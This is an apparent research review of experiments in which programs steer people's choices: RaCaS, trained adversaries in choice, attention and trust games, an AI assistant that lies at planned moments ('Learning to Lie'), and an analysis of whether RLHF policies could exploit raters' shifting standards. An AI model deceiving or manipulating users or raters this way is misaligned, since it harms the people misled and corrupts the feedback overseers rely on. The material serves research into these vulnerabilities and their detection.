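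Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of predictability from a sense of control, a dislike of uncertainty or the direct effect of the rewards. They propose comparing algorithms that differ in how regular their rewards are. If people liked the target just as much when its rewards came equally often but at irregular intervals, still without long gaps, that would suggest the pattern itself is unimportant.

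### Steering without an accurate model

RaCaS doesn't use a fitted equation or estimate a participant's learning rate. Its designers started with a hunch about people, wrote a few rules and adjusted them through informal tests. They describe several of the settings as arbitrary. Exploiting how people learn may therefore not require an accurate model of learning. A rough pattern can be enough if the designer can watch how each person responds and adjust. This makes exploitation by a policy somewhat more plausible, because training also works by trial and error. But RaCaS's central idea came from human insight, so the competition can't show whether training would find a similar trick. A separate experiment, which trained an adversary on the same task, addresses that question more directly.

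Unlike the winning CATIE schedule, RaCaS could react to each participant, so its lead doesn't show that intuition beats modeling. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the ability to react added six percentage points, from 64% to 70%, and RaCaS led the best static schedule by about five. A dynamic program built on a good model of people might have beaten RaCaS.

### Who resisted, and what was at stake

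How often people chose the target under RaCaS varied widely. The published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eight would have chosen the target less than half the time. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues show the records of three participants. The most biased stayed with the target for long stretches while the pattern unfolded. The least biased kept switching to the other side, which suspended the pattern, and found some of the rewards that the program had saved for the end.

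Under RaCaS, participants who explored more, choosing the target 40% to 60% of the time, found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. Overall, RaCaS participants found about 25.4, no better than random clicking. People assigned to the other algorithms found roughly three to five more. Each reward was worth a cent, so being steered by RaCaS cost the average participant no more than about five cents.

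Participants had so little to lose that settling for an easy pattern may have been a sensible way to get through a dull task. Larger stakes might have made them check the other side more often. The participants were anonymous, and the organizers didn't record their age or sex, so we can't tell from the data whether some groups were easier to steer. Participants also had no reason to suspect that someone was placing the rewards to influence them. A person who knew this might have guessed that the neglected side would eventually produce rewards.

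Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their result with research on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. They cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, while RaCaS had an effect of 1.16. The comparison favors RaCaS because it had a hundred chances to influence each person and controlled every payout they received. A policy has far less control over an ordinary user, and even less over a paid annotator.

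## An adversary trained against a model of human choice

Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem wrote the rules of RaCaS by hand. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead trained a program to steer people in the same two-choice task, using only records of ordinary play. New participants steered by the program chose the target 70% of the time, about as often as under RaCaS.

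Dezfouli and colleagues call such a program an adversary. The term comes from research on image recognition, where tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it. They looked for something similar in people, a sequence of ordinary-looking events that pushes someone toward choices the adversary's designer wants.

### Building the adversary in three steps

The first step is to fit a learner model to people playing normally. Dezfouli and colleagues used a small recurrent neural network whose inputs are the person's last choice, its outcome and what is now on the screen. They call the numbers it carries from trial to trial its internal state. In an earlier paper, *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), Dezfouli and other colleagues had found that this kind of network predicted choices better than versions of Q-learning did.

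The second step is to freeze the learner model and train the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary receives the learner model's internal state, which summarizes the game so far, and sets the next outcome. The learner model then makes a choice, and the adversary earns a point if that choice is the target. Training maximizes the adversary's points over the whole game, so it can learn to give up a point now to gain several later. This takes hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run on live participants. For the two-choice task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries with 18 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best over 2,000 simulated games.

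In the third step, the adversary plays against new people, who make the choices in place of the learner model. The model receives each person's choices and outcomes, updates its internal state and passes that state to the adversary, which sets the next outcome.

An adversary that reacts to the person in this way is closed-loop. Dezfouli and colleagues also built an open-loop adversary, which trains on the learner model too but gets no information about what the person has done. The Choice Engineering Competition made the same distinction between its dynamic and static tracks.

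### The two-choice task

The adversary had to follow the competition's rule of 25 rewards on each side over 100 trials. Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 simulated Q-learning players. The adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, although nothing in its training identified them as Q-learners. It scored 73.8% against the learner model, so the model was a very good substitute for the Q-learning algorithm it had copied.

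For human players, they fitted the learner model to 484 people from Dan and Loewenstein's published data. These people probably came from the pool that the competition's organizers describe in *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*. Nobody in that pool had faced anyone trying to steer them; 400 people played random schedules with 25 rewards on each side, and another 100 played a schedule with 33 on one side and 17 on the other.

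The adversary then played against 157 new people on Mechanical Turk. They chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the learner model in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed.

### What the adversary learned to do

Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the adversary's tactics from simulated games against the learner model. In one game, the adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated player was choosing the target consistently, it rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and hardly changed the player's preference. Meanwhile, it used up the other option's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to choose that option. When the player did choose it, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

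In a second game, the simulated player tended to alternate. After it tried the non-target side and got no reward, it usually went back to the target on the next trial. The adversary put a reward on the non-target side on exactly that trial.

Hiding rewards like this only works if individual choices are predictable. Suppose a player has a steady 80% chance of choosing the target. Wherever the rewards fall, the player will find about 20 of the target's 25 in 80 clicks, and about 5 of the other side's 25 in 20 clicks. Both sides reward a quarter of clicks, so the adversary gains nothing. Now suppose the chance of choosing the other side is 35% on half the trials and 5% on the rest. The player still clicks there about 20 times. But if all 25 of that side's rewards fall on the 5% trials, the player will find only about one of them, and that side will seem to reward about 6% of clicks.

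RaCaS used several of the same tactics, including a generous start, hidden rewards and an easier offer to players who had switched away. This experiment shows that training can, for the most part, find tactics like a human designer's, a question the competition left open. But the adversary had a large advantage because it controlled every outcome and its training rewarded it directly for steering players.

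Different tactics worked on simulated Q-learners. In the first half, the adversary placed a few rewards on the target and none on the other side, which was enough to hold the target's share at 70% to 80%. Near the end, it used up the other side's rewards while rewarding the target more often to compensate.

Steering this precise depends on having a model of the right kind of learner, and neither adversary did well against the other's opponent. The one built for humans got only 55.2% from Q-learners, and the one built for Q-learners got 58.1% from humans. Both figures come from simulations with the fitted networks, according to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, so no live participant faced the adversary built for Q-learners. The figures still fit with Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, in which schedules optimized for CATIE barely moved Q-learning players.

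### Rearranging a test of attention

The second experiment used a go/no-go task, in which people press the space bar when they see a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. On 90% of the 350 trials, the correct response was to press. The adversary had no rewards to assign and could choose only when the rare symbols appeared. It was open-loop, so it could not react to anyone's mistakes.

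Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to data from 770 people who had seen the symbols in random order, and tested the adversary on 139 others. People made 11.7 errors on average under the adversary's order and 9.5 under the random one. Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors, so if the adversary pushed some people past that limit, the true effect is slightly larger.

The adversary moved rare symbols toward the end of the session, when people in the random condition were making more mistakes on them. It did not bunch them all at the end, probably because people would then have stayed alert for that short stretch.

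This is weaker evidence of steering than the two-choice result, because much of the adversary's success may come from timing. People get worse at holding back as the session goes on, whatever the adversary does.

### Earning trust and spending it

The third experiment used a trust game with participants as investors and the adversary as trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee could repay 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount.

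Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to data from 232 people who had played against a trustee that repaid random shares. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment. The researchers then trained two adversaries against this model. MAX was trained to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds, and FAIR was trained to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

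MAX began with high repayments, cut them sharply later and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75%. This can be profitable. For example, if an investor sends 4 units, which become 12, repaying 75% leaves the trustee with 3 instead of 12. But if the investor then sends 16 units in the next round, the trustee will have 48 to divide. A trustee trained to maximize only the current round's earnings would never make that first repayment.

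FAIR also depended on people investing. An investor who sends 10 of their 20 units gives the trustee 30, so if the trustee repays a third, both players have 20. But if the investment is below 5 units, the trustee ends behind even if it repays nothing. FAIR therefore made large repayments in the early rounds to encourage investment, and later adjusted its repayments to even out the totals. Its only training reward came after the tenth round, so it had learned to make early moves whose benefit came much later.

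Both adversaries met their goals with real people. MAX, tested on 209 people, earned more than FAIR or the random trustee did. FAIR, tested on 155, left a smaller gap in earnings than either of the others. The same method can therefore serve either a selfish or a cooperative goal. It is unclear how much of MAX's profit came from building trust, because Dezfouli and colleagues did not test a trustee that repaid a small, fixed share, which might also have earned more than the random one.

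### An assistant that lies at chosen moments

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale et al., 2025) used a similar method in a setting closer to rating AI answers. Teams of three students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and then divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right.

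For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the other fifteen, it decided each round whether to answer correctly or lie, aiming to keep the team's score low. When it lied, it agreed with the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that student was wrong in that round. It timed its lies using a fitted model of how the team's trust would respond, because a wrong answer does more damage when the team trusts the assistant but also reduces that trust.

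Thirteen teams scored significantly lower when attacked by an assistant that used a neural network as its model of trust and planned five rounds ahead than they did in rounds without an attack. Scores also fell for twelve other teams, whose assistant used an equation adapted from earlier psychological work, but that drop could have been chance (p = 0.12). With so few teams, neither result is precise. Musaffar and colleagues didn't test an assistant that lied equally often at random moments, so the damage may have come more from the number of lies than from their timing.

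The students gave the assistant's answers fewer points as it made more mistakes. They could do this because they saw the correct answer after every round, and the assistant's model needed the same information to predict their trust. Without that feedback, paid raters would find it harder to notice they were being misled, but a model would also lack the records it needs to learn how their trust changes.

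### Predicting who will be susceptible

If an adversary relies on regularities in how people learn, a person's earlier behavior might show how easy that person is to steer. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues claimed to have found such a sign. They replaced larger networks with ones that carry only four numbers from trial to trial, and examined how adversaries changed behavior in a two-choice task and a go/no-go task.

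Their analysis uses a method from Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. It measures a person's current preference between options A and B by the logit,

L = log[P(choose A) / P(choose B)]

L is zero when the person is indifferent. Each kind of event, such as choosing A and getting nothing, pushes L up or down by an amount that depends on its current value. If the same event kept happening, L would settle at a value called a fixed point.

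George and colleagues report that the fixed point for one unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary, which changes a slight lean toward one option (56%) into a clear preference for the other (75%). The two published abstracts of *Attractor Inversion* differ on the extent of the change. According to one, the adversary reshapes the entire landscape of fixed points. According to the other, only the fixed points for unrewarded choices shift in the two-choice task, and those for rewarded choices show no significant change (p = 0.396).

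The paper also reports a correlation of −0.60 between people's fixed points at baseline and their susceptibility to the adversary. About 36% of people resisted, and they had been nearly indifferent at baseline. A correlation of that size would account for about a third of the variation in susceptibility, which would be impressive for a prediction made before steering began.

But part of the negative correlation may be a statistical artifact. The reported slope of −0.86 logits per logit suggests that susceptibility was measured as a change in logits. If the change is from each person's own baseline, a negative correlation would appear even without any real link. Two unrelated measurements with the same spread would give a correlation of about −0.71 between the first measurement and the change, with a slope of −1. To rule this out, someone would have to estimate each person's baseline from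 two separate sets of trials, using one estimate to predict susceptibility and the other to calculate the change.

The study probably reanalyzes data from Dezfouli and colleagues, though neither abstract names the source. It covers two of their three tasks and describes its small networks as replacements for "opaque GRU surrogates". Dezfouli and colleagues used GRUs, a common type of recurrent network, as their learner models. If the data are the same, different people faced the adversary and supplied the ordinary play, so any before-and-after comparison for an individual must rely partly on simulation.

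The go/no-go result also looks odd compared with the behavior in the original experiment. The fixed point for rare symbols moved from −2.81 to +1.32, equivalent to the probability of one response rising from 6% to 79%, but people in that experiment made only about two extra errors in 350 trials. A fixed point describes what would happen after many rare symbols in a row, which hardly ever occurs when 90% of symbols are common.

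George and colleagues propose an audit based on their method. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's log of choices and rewards, compute the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose value had drifted outside the normal range. This would need a lot of data. Ji-An and colleagues found that tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat conventional models, although in one task with mice, adding other animals' data to the training reduced this from 3,000 to 350. False alarms would be another problem. A person's fitted parameters can change considerably when superficial features of a task change, so an auditor might mistake the effect of a redesigned menu for manipulation.

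### Histories the model has never seen

An adversary will push people into sequences that ordinary play rarely produces, and Dezfouli and colleagues point out that a learner model fitted to ordinary play may predict people's reactions to them poorly. To limit this problem, which statisticians call covariate shift, they kept their networks small, with three to ten units.

Covariate shift may help explain why the adversary reached 76.4% in simulation but only 70% with people. An adversary trained on the learner model will learn to exploit some of the model's errors. But the gap was only 0.4 points for Q-learners, whose training data also came from ordinary play. A fitted model can therefore remain accurate against an adversary, at least when the real learner follows a simple rule and the data are plentiful. The experiment can't separate covariate shift from a difference between the two groups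 of people as an explanation for the larger gap.

As a remedy, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest collecting data from people facing the adversary, refitting the learner model and repeating. They conjecture that this will often converge. Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, tried a related procedure with 1,400 people, each of whom made fifty predictions of the next item in a sequence of zeros and ones. They aimed to expose weaknesses in the model, not to steer anyone.

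Godara and colleagues first fitted a network to data from people predicting random sequences, such as flips of a biased coin. They then searched for the kind of sequence on which this network would do worst compared with an ideal learner, and found an almost perfect alternation of zeros and ones. The network had learned only to follow the more common item, but people noticed the alternation. The researchers added the new data, refitted the network and searched again. In every round, people did better than the network had predicted, but by the sixth, the refitted network did almost as well as people.

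So people have strategies that ordinary data may not reveal, and a model that lacks them will overestimate how easily some sequences can fool a person. A few rounds of refitting fixed this for a family of sequences with four adjustable settings. Conversations vary in far more ways, so a learner model of chatbot users would probably need many more rounds.

### How a reward model differs from a learner model

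RLHF resembles this method in outline, since it too trains a second system against a network fitted to human choices. But the two fitted networks represent different things:

| | Learner model | Reward model in standard RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to | Sequences of choices and outcomes | Comparisons treated as separate events |
| Input | The person's history so far | One prompt and one response |
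| Output | Probability of each next choice | A score for the response |
| Memory of earlier trials | Yes | Normally none |
| Training goal of the second system | Target behavior over a whole game | High score for each response, with a penalty for straying |

The missing memory matters most. Suppose a policy gives responses y₁ and y₂ to prompts x₁ and x₂. A reward model without memory gives them a total score of

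r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂)

If the prompts are independent, y₁ has no effect on the second score. Even a policy trained to maximize the total could not gain by giving a poor first answer to make the second look better. A learner model would add the rater's state s, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did, and let the first response change it:

r(x₁, y₁ | s₁) + r(x₂, y₂ | s₂), where s₂ depends on s₁, x₁ and y₁

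Now the first response can raise or lower the second score. The adversaries trained by Dezfouli and colleagues could learn their tactics only because the learner model included this dependence. An ordinary reward model has no such dependence for a policy to learn to exploit, even if real raters do change in the way the second formula describes.

There are two partial exceptions. In a long conversation, the prompt includes the earlier turns, so a reward model could learn that people judge an answer differently after a series of bad ones. And when developers collect new labels from raters whose standards have shifted, the next reward model will reflect the shift, but only as a new average that isn't linked to the outputs that caused it.

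The policy also has less information about its audience. A policy whose outputs go to paid annotators is open-loop, because it has no information about who will read a response or what that person has just read. A chatbot with access to earlier conversations with the same user is closer to a closed-loop adversary. Logs of such conversations that link each thumbs-up to a user and a date would also be better data for a learner model than the usual datasets of isolated comparisons.

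## Experiments in which the person and the machine both adapt

RaCaS and the trained adversaries steered people who were collecting rewards. People who train an animal or a robot with praise and punishment are more like raters, because they give the rewards. Trainers watch the learner change, and their opinion of an action may depend on what the learner did before.

### Training a dog that used to misbehave

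In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a small grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, labeled from a mild electric shock and scolding up to praise and treats. The dog followed a script, so the feedback had no effect on it.

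The experimenters told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. On its first two walks, a bad dog cut straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. All the trainers therefore judged the same first step, and only the dog's history differed:

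| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback was higher after bad behavior than after either alternative (p < 0.01 for both comparisons), while the other two groups did not differ reliably. The evidence that formerly bad dogs got positive feedback, rather than just less negative feedback, is weaker because it rests on a one-sided test with p just under 0.05. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. The paper doesn't report the number of trainers.

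MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people reward improvement over the learner's current behavior. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total expected if the learner acts as it usually does. Suppose the best route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk across the green squares 0. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares, 0 for one that usually takes the detour, and −4 for one that usually takes the best route.

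This explanation fits the main result but not every number. Trainers of the alright dog should have given feedback near zero, but they gave the lowest average of all. Perhaps they had already marked the detour down on two walks and were losing patience with a dog that ignored them. Trainers may also have been lenient with a dog because they had been told it was bad. The experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the dog's behavior, since the two always went together.

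Even so, the result bears on a question the gambling experiments left open. These trainers tended to reward pleasant surprises, which would favor a policy that keeps expectations low.

### Why feedback tapers off

Trainers also tend to give less feedback as training goes on. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trainers gave much less feedback after the early stage in all four versions of the experiment. The advantage could explain this, because once a learner nearly always takes the right action, Q and V are almost equal and there is little improvement left to praise. But feedback would also fall if trainers got tired or thought the job was done. The dog experiment is better evidence because the groups differed after only two walks and everyone had to respond to every step.

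Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How Humans Teach Agents*, tried a more direct test, with a learner that chose worse actions when its trainer's feedback became less frequent. The mistakes brought more feedback, which fatigue alone wouldn't predict. This is a small example of a machine getting more from its trainer by behaving worse, but the researchers wrote that rule themselves, and more frequent feedback is different from higher ratings.

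A robot's record can also affect whether people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put colored shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the competent arm would have succeeded on 75% of its 64 attempts and the incompetent arm on 25%. People objected sooner when the competent arm went off course, at least when its movements were easy to read, and they sometimes corrected it unnecessarily. They more often let the incompetent arm make mistakes. Wang and colleagues had predicted the reverse, that people would trust the competent arm too much and interfere too often with the incompetent one.

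This could be because people held the incompetent arm to lower standards, or because correcting it took more effort. That arm needed help on 48 attempts, compared with 16 for the competent one, and each correction meant physically pushing it. Whatever the reason, the missing corrections are a problem for any algorithm that treats the lack of a correction as approval, because the worse robot gets more approval for its mistakes.

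The arm, like the dog, followed a script, although participants believed it was learning from them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on robot teaching and found this kind of one-sided adaptation in several. Teachers exaggerated their actions and changed their timing for robots that could not learn, because the robots' gaze and responses made them seem able to.

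### Machines that learn from a moving standard

When the machine does learn, treating a trainer's changing standard as fixed can undo its training. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with TAMER, an earlier method that predicts how much feedback each action will get and picks the action with the highest prediction. They used many rapid rewards to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. That reward was less than TAMER had come to predict for staying still, so it lowered the prediction for that action, and the robot drove forward.

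COACH treats human feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any positive feedback makes an action more likely. It learned five behaviors in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of its inventors. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes any training signal that depends on the learner's current ability as closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

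MacGlashan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that agents built to accumulate praise often loop through a sequence of actions that earns more praise than blame on each pass. These loops exploit a fixed weakness rather than the trainer's learning.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, suspected that people reward exploration early on and later expect results. They looked for this change in recordings of 50 people who had scored game-playing agents in real time, for five or ten minutes per game, while the agents learned. Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to map short clips so that similar ones were close together, then colored each clip by its score. Neighboring clips often had very different scores, even when they looked almost identical.

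This is weak evidence that standards shifted. Inattention, slow reactions and random scoring would also give similar clips different scores. Clips that look alike can also deserve different scores, because entering an empty room to look for treasure is sensible the first time and wasteful the second. To find a shift, Ji and Chen would have to show that scores for the same behavior moved in a consistent direction, or at least differed more between distant moments than between close ones, and the maps show neither.

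Ji and Chen's training method takes ten consecutive scores, covering about five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairwise comparisons, counting a pair as a tie if the scores are very close. It then fits a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater's standard cancels out of these comparisons if it holds steady for the five seconds. Agents did worse when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, which is some indirect evidence that a person's scores are more comparable over seconds than over minutes. In all three games, the method beat one that predicted raw scores when the feedback came from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, it fell slightly behind in one game.

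Comparing short clips could also make it harder for an agent to exploit a rater's changing standards, because lowering the rater's expectations a minute earlier would help both clips about equally.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) let the rating scale change. Early in training, when most attempts are poor, the scale has several grades to distinguish among them. As the agent improves, the method merges these into a single "low quality" grade and adds new grades when performance exceeds the old range. Kharyal and colleagues justify this by citing "response shift", a term from research on how patients' internal standards change when they rate their own quality of life.

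The experiments didn't test whether raters' standards shift in this way. In those where the scale changed during training, a program generated the ratings from a fixed reward function. In a separate study, eight people rated a fixed set of recordings, so they never watched an agent improve in response to their ratings.

### Helping someone who is still learning

A machine can also use a person's learning for that person's benefit. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot that helps someone play slot machines with unknown payout rates. In each round, the player suggests a slot machine, and the robot decides which one to play. Only the player sees whether it paid out, so the robot has to infer the payouts from what the player suggests next.

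One simple player stays with a machine that has just paid out and switches at random when it hasn't. Alone, this player does poorly because it abandons even the best machine whenever that machine fails to pay. The same habit is useful when a robot chooses which machine to play, because the player's next suggestion reveals the result. After the robot plays machine 3, for example, the player suggests machine 3 if it paid out and a different machine if it didn't. The robot can therefore work out every payout and follow the best possible strategy, using the player only as a source of information.

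Chan and colleagues tested this in simulation with four machines and 50 rounds. They trained the robot, a recurrent neural network, by reinforcement learning against simulated players, much as Dezfouli and colleagues later trained their adversaries. With help, the stay-or-switch player earned an average of 3.5 fewer rewards than the best machine would have given. The best strategy without help fell 3.2 short. Across the simulated players, those whose suggestions revealed more about the best machine did better with help (correlation of −0.82 between information and losses). Such predictability would presumably help an adversary just as much.

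In another version, the robot could either play a machine itself or let the player choose. It learned to begin by trying all the machines, which gave the player a good idea of the payouts. It then let the player choose for a while, inferred which machine the player thought was best, and played that one for the remaining rounds. The robot learned to shape the player's early experience because this made the player's later choices more useful. A robot trained with players who already knew the payouts skipped the first stage.

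One simulated player usually chose the machine that had given the best rewards so far. A robot trained to help this kind of player raised the player's total by about two rewards, but a robot that wrongly assumed the player already knew the best machine lowered it by about four. All of these players were programs. People don't follow any rule this exactly, so it is unclear how well such a robot would do with them.

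Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that simulated learners sometimes reveal more about their preferences than simulated experts do. Suppose each of two buttons gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows the buttons are equivalent, so the expert's choice between them doesn't reveal which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably prefers apples.

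To benefit from this, an observer has to know that the person is learning. In one of Giles and Chan's tests there were 25 possible sets of preferences, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. An observer who wrongly assumed that the person's behavior was fixed did barely better than that after 181 demonstrations. Giles and Chan mention that the assumption also fails when labelers come to understand their instructions better as they work.

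### A robot that plans around a person's learning

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, moved from slot machines to robot arms and tested their method on real people. A person who steers an unfamiliar arm has some idea of how it responds to commands. Tian and colleagues represent that idea by a list of numbers, θ, which changes with experience:

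θ at step t + 1 = f(starting θ, everything the person has seen and done so far)

The study estimates f by fitting a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to recordings of people learning to steer the arm. Nobody can observe θ directly, so the fitting procedure assumes that people choose nearly the best commands given what they currently believe. It searches for the f and the starting beliefs that make the recorded commands most likely.

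The robot's planner treats θ as part of the state, alongside the position of the arm. It can plan to change a belief the way it plans a movement, by choosing actions for their effect several steps later. The robot acts through shared control, in which the arm carries out the average of the person's command and the robot's.

In one simulation, a person wanted to put an object in a tray without noticing that it was too full. The robot earned reward for getting the object to the empty tray and lost some for overriding the person. The reward had no term for changing the person's mind. The planner still had the robot push hard at the start. The simulated person then adopted the new goal, and the robot could mostly stop intervening. A planner that assumed the person's goal was fixed worked against the person's commands for a while, then followed them. This is a clear example of an influence incentive,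 though the simulated people changed their goals by rules that Tian and colleagues had written.

The study with real people examined their beliefs about the arm, not their goals. Twelve people supplied the recordings used to fit f, and ten others used hand gestures to guide the arm through four points on a table. The researchers added a constant drift in one direction, which participants had to learn to correct. Each participant used one arm programmed to teach them about its drift and another with a different drift, which they had to work out themselves.

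The teaching arm began by exaggerating the drift, which made it easier to notice. People's commands were closer to optimal with the teaching arm than with the other arm (p = 0.001). But they didn't report that their control had improved more (p = 0.689) or that they understood the arm better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions, at about a minute per attempt, were too short for people to notice the difference.

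This shows that a planner with a fitted model of learning can change how real people act in a physical task. It is less clear that people learned faster. Tian and colleagues measured commands while the robot was still intervening and report no test with the teaching switched off, so some of the improvement may have been a reaction to the robot's movements. The benefit also didn't clearly grow between the first and second halves of the session (p = 0.098), though it probably would have if people were learning faster. The survey asked people about their own performance and understanding, so it doesn't show whether they would notice being steered toward something they didn't want.

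### When the machine wants something else

The teaching robot's reward falls as the gap between the person's belief θ and a target θ* grows. Tian and colleagues set θ* to the arm's true properties, but given a false target, the same planner would search for movements that taught people something false about the arm. The false belief might not last, because the arm would behave differently as soon as the robot stopped intervening. Raters who can't check whether an answer is right don't get this kind of correcting evidence.

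Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran an experiment in which people and a machine had conflicting goals. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their action, h, and on the machine's action, m, which they could not see. The machine minimized its own cost function, which had a different best outcome.

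In their third experiment, with 20 people, the machine responded to each human action h with m = Lh. It tried two slightly different values of L, compared its own costs and adjusted L in the direction that lowered them. After repeated adjustments, people had moved close to the outcome that was best for the machine, which left them worse off. The machine's final cost was not significantly above the lowest possible.

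A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the person chooses h, the machine chooses m, and the person's cost is (h − 4)² + m². If the machine does nothing (m = 0), the person's best choice is h = 4, and the cost is 0. If the machine responds with m = h, the best choice is 2 and the cost is 8. If it responds with m = 3h, the best choice is 0.4 and the cost is 14.4. A machine whose objective is to keep h near zero can do so by responding more steeply, even though the person always makes the best available choice.

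The machine needed only repeated trials with the same person, not a model of how people learn. It exploited people's ability to adapt, so learning well did not protect them. Unlike the estate agent's trick, the effect does not depend on the order of earlier trials once people have found their best response to the machine's rule.

It was essential that the machine compared its rules only after people had spent a trial adjusting to each one, because each rule then got credit for the adjustment it caused. A company would give the same kind of credit if it chose between two versions of a chatbot by users' approval after a month, but not if it scored each answer separately.

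## How raters' standards drift over a labeling job

Paid raters often do the same job for weeks or months, so their standards may change even if no machine is adapting to them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, called this "labeler drift". At OpenAI, they trained a policy on labelers' comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. They worried that the labelers' criteria would shift as new people joined and existing ones gained practice, making some policies seem better or worse than they were.

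### OpenAI's control comparisons

To check for drift, Stiennon and colleagues put control comparisons into most batches. Each paired a human-written summary with one from a baseline model trained only to imitate such summaries. The researchers tracked how often labelers preferred each kind, since a change in that rate over time would probably mean the labelers' preferences were changing. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

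The labelers' shared standard therefore probably didn't move far, but the appendix on the check gives no numbers. Suppose each batch had 400 control comparisons and labelers preferred the model's summary in 40% of them. The standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points, so the rates in two batches would have to differ by about 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Smaller shifts can matter because training amplifies slight preferences.

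The check could also miss larger shifts. It pools all the labelers, so if one grows stricter about accuracy while another grows more lenient, the changes can cancel out. The training data also pair human-written summaries with four successive baseline models over the project, and the rate is comparable over time only while the baseline stays the same.

The control comparisons contain nothing written by the policy, which is the biggest gap for studying exploitation. If labelers grew tired of a phrase that only the policy overused, they would start rating its summaries lower, but the control rate would not change.

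The researchers also supervised the labelers closely. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labelers on the same items. They also gave regular feedback, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits, which are similar measures, to counter drift. The researchers' supervision may have kept the labelers' standards steady. If it did, a less closely managed project could see more drift.

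### Four explanations for the same change

Suppose a rater approves 60% of answers in May and 45% in June. The rater's standard may have risen, but there are other possible explanations, and a plain list of labels can't distinguish them:

| Explanation | What to expect | Record that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed standard | Repeated items get new labels, mostly in one direction | The rater's identity, the order of items and hidden repeats |
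| Growing skill | Labels move closer to answers that experts have checked | Items with known answers, spread over the whole job |
| Fatigue | Errors increase during a shift and fall after a break | Times of each label and each break |
| Changed mix of items | The overall rate moves, but repeated items keep their labels | The source of each item and hidden repeats |

The mix of items that raters see can change a lot as a policy trains. When the OpenAI researchers labeled summaries themselves, they agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest, which paired two summaries from the same trained policy. If the share of hard comparisons rose from 20% to 80%, agreement would fall from 77% to 68% even if no rater's standards changed. Something like this probably happened in the project, because the first three rounds of reward models used no comparisons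 of two summaries from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning, while such pairs made up about half of the roughly 17,600 comparisons added for the last round.

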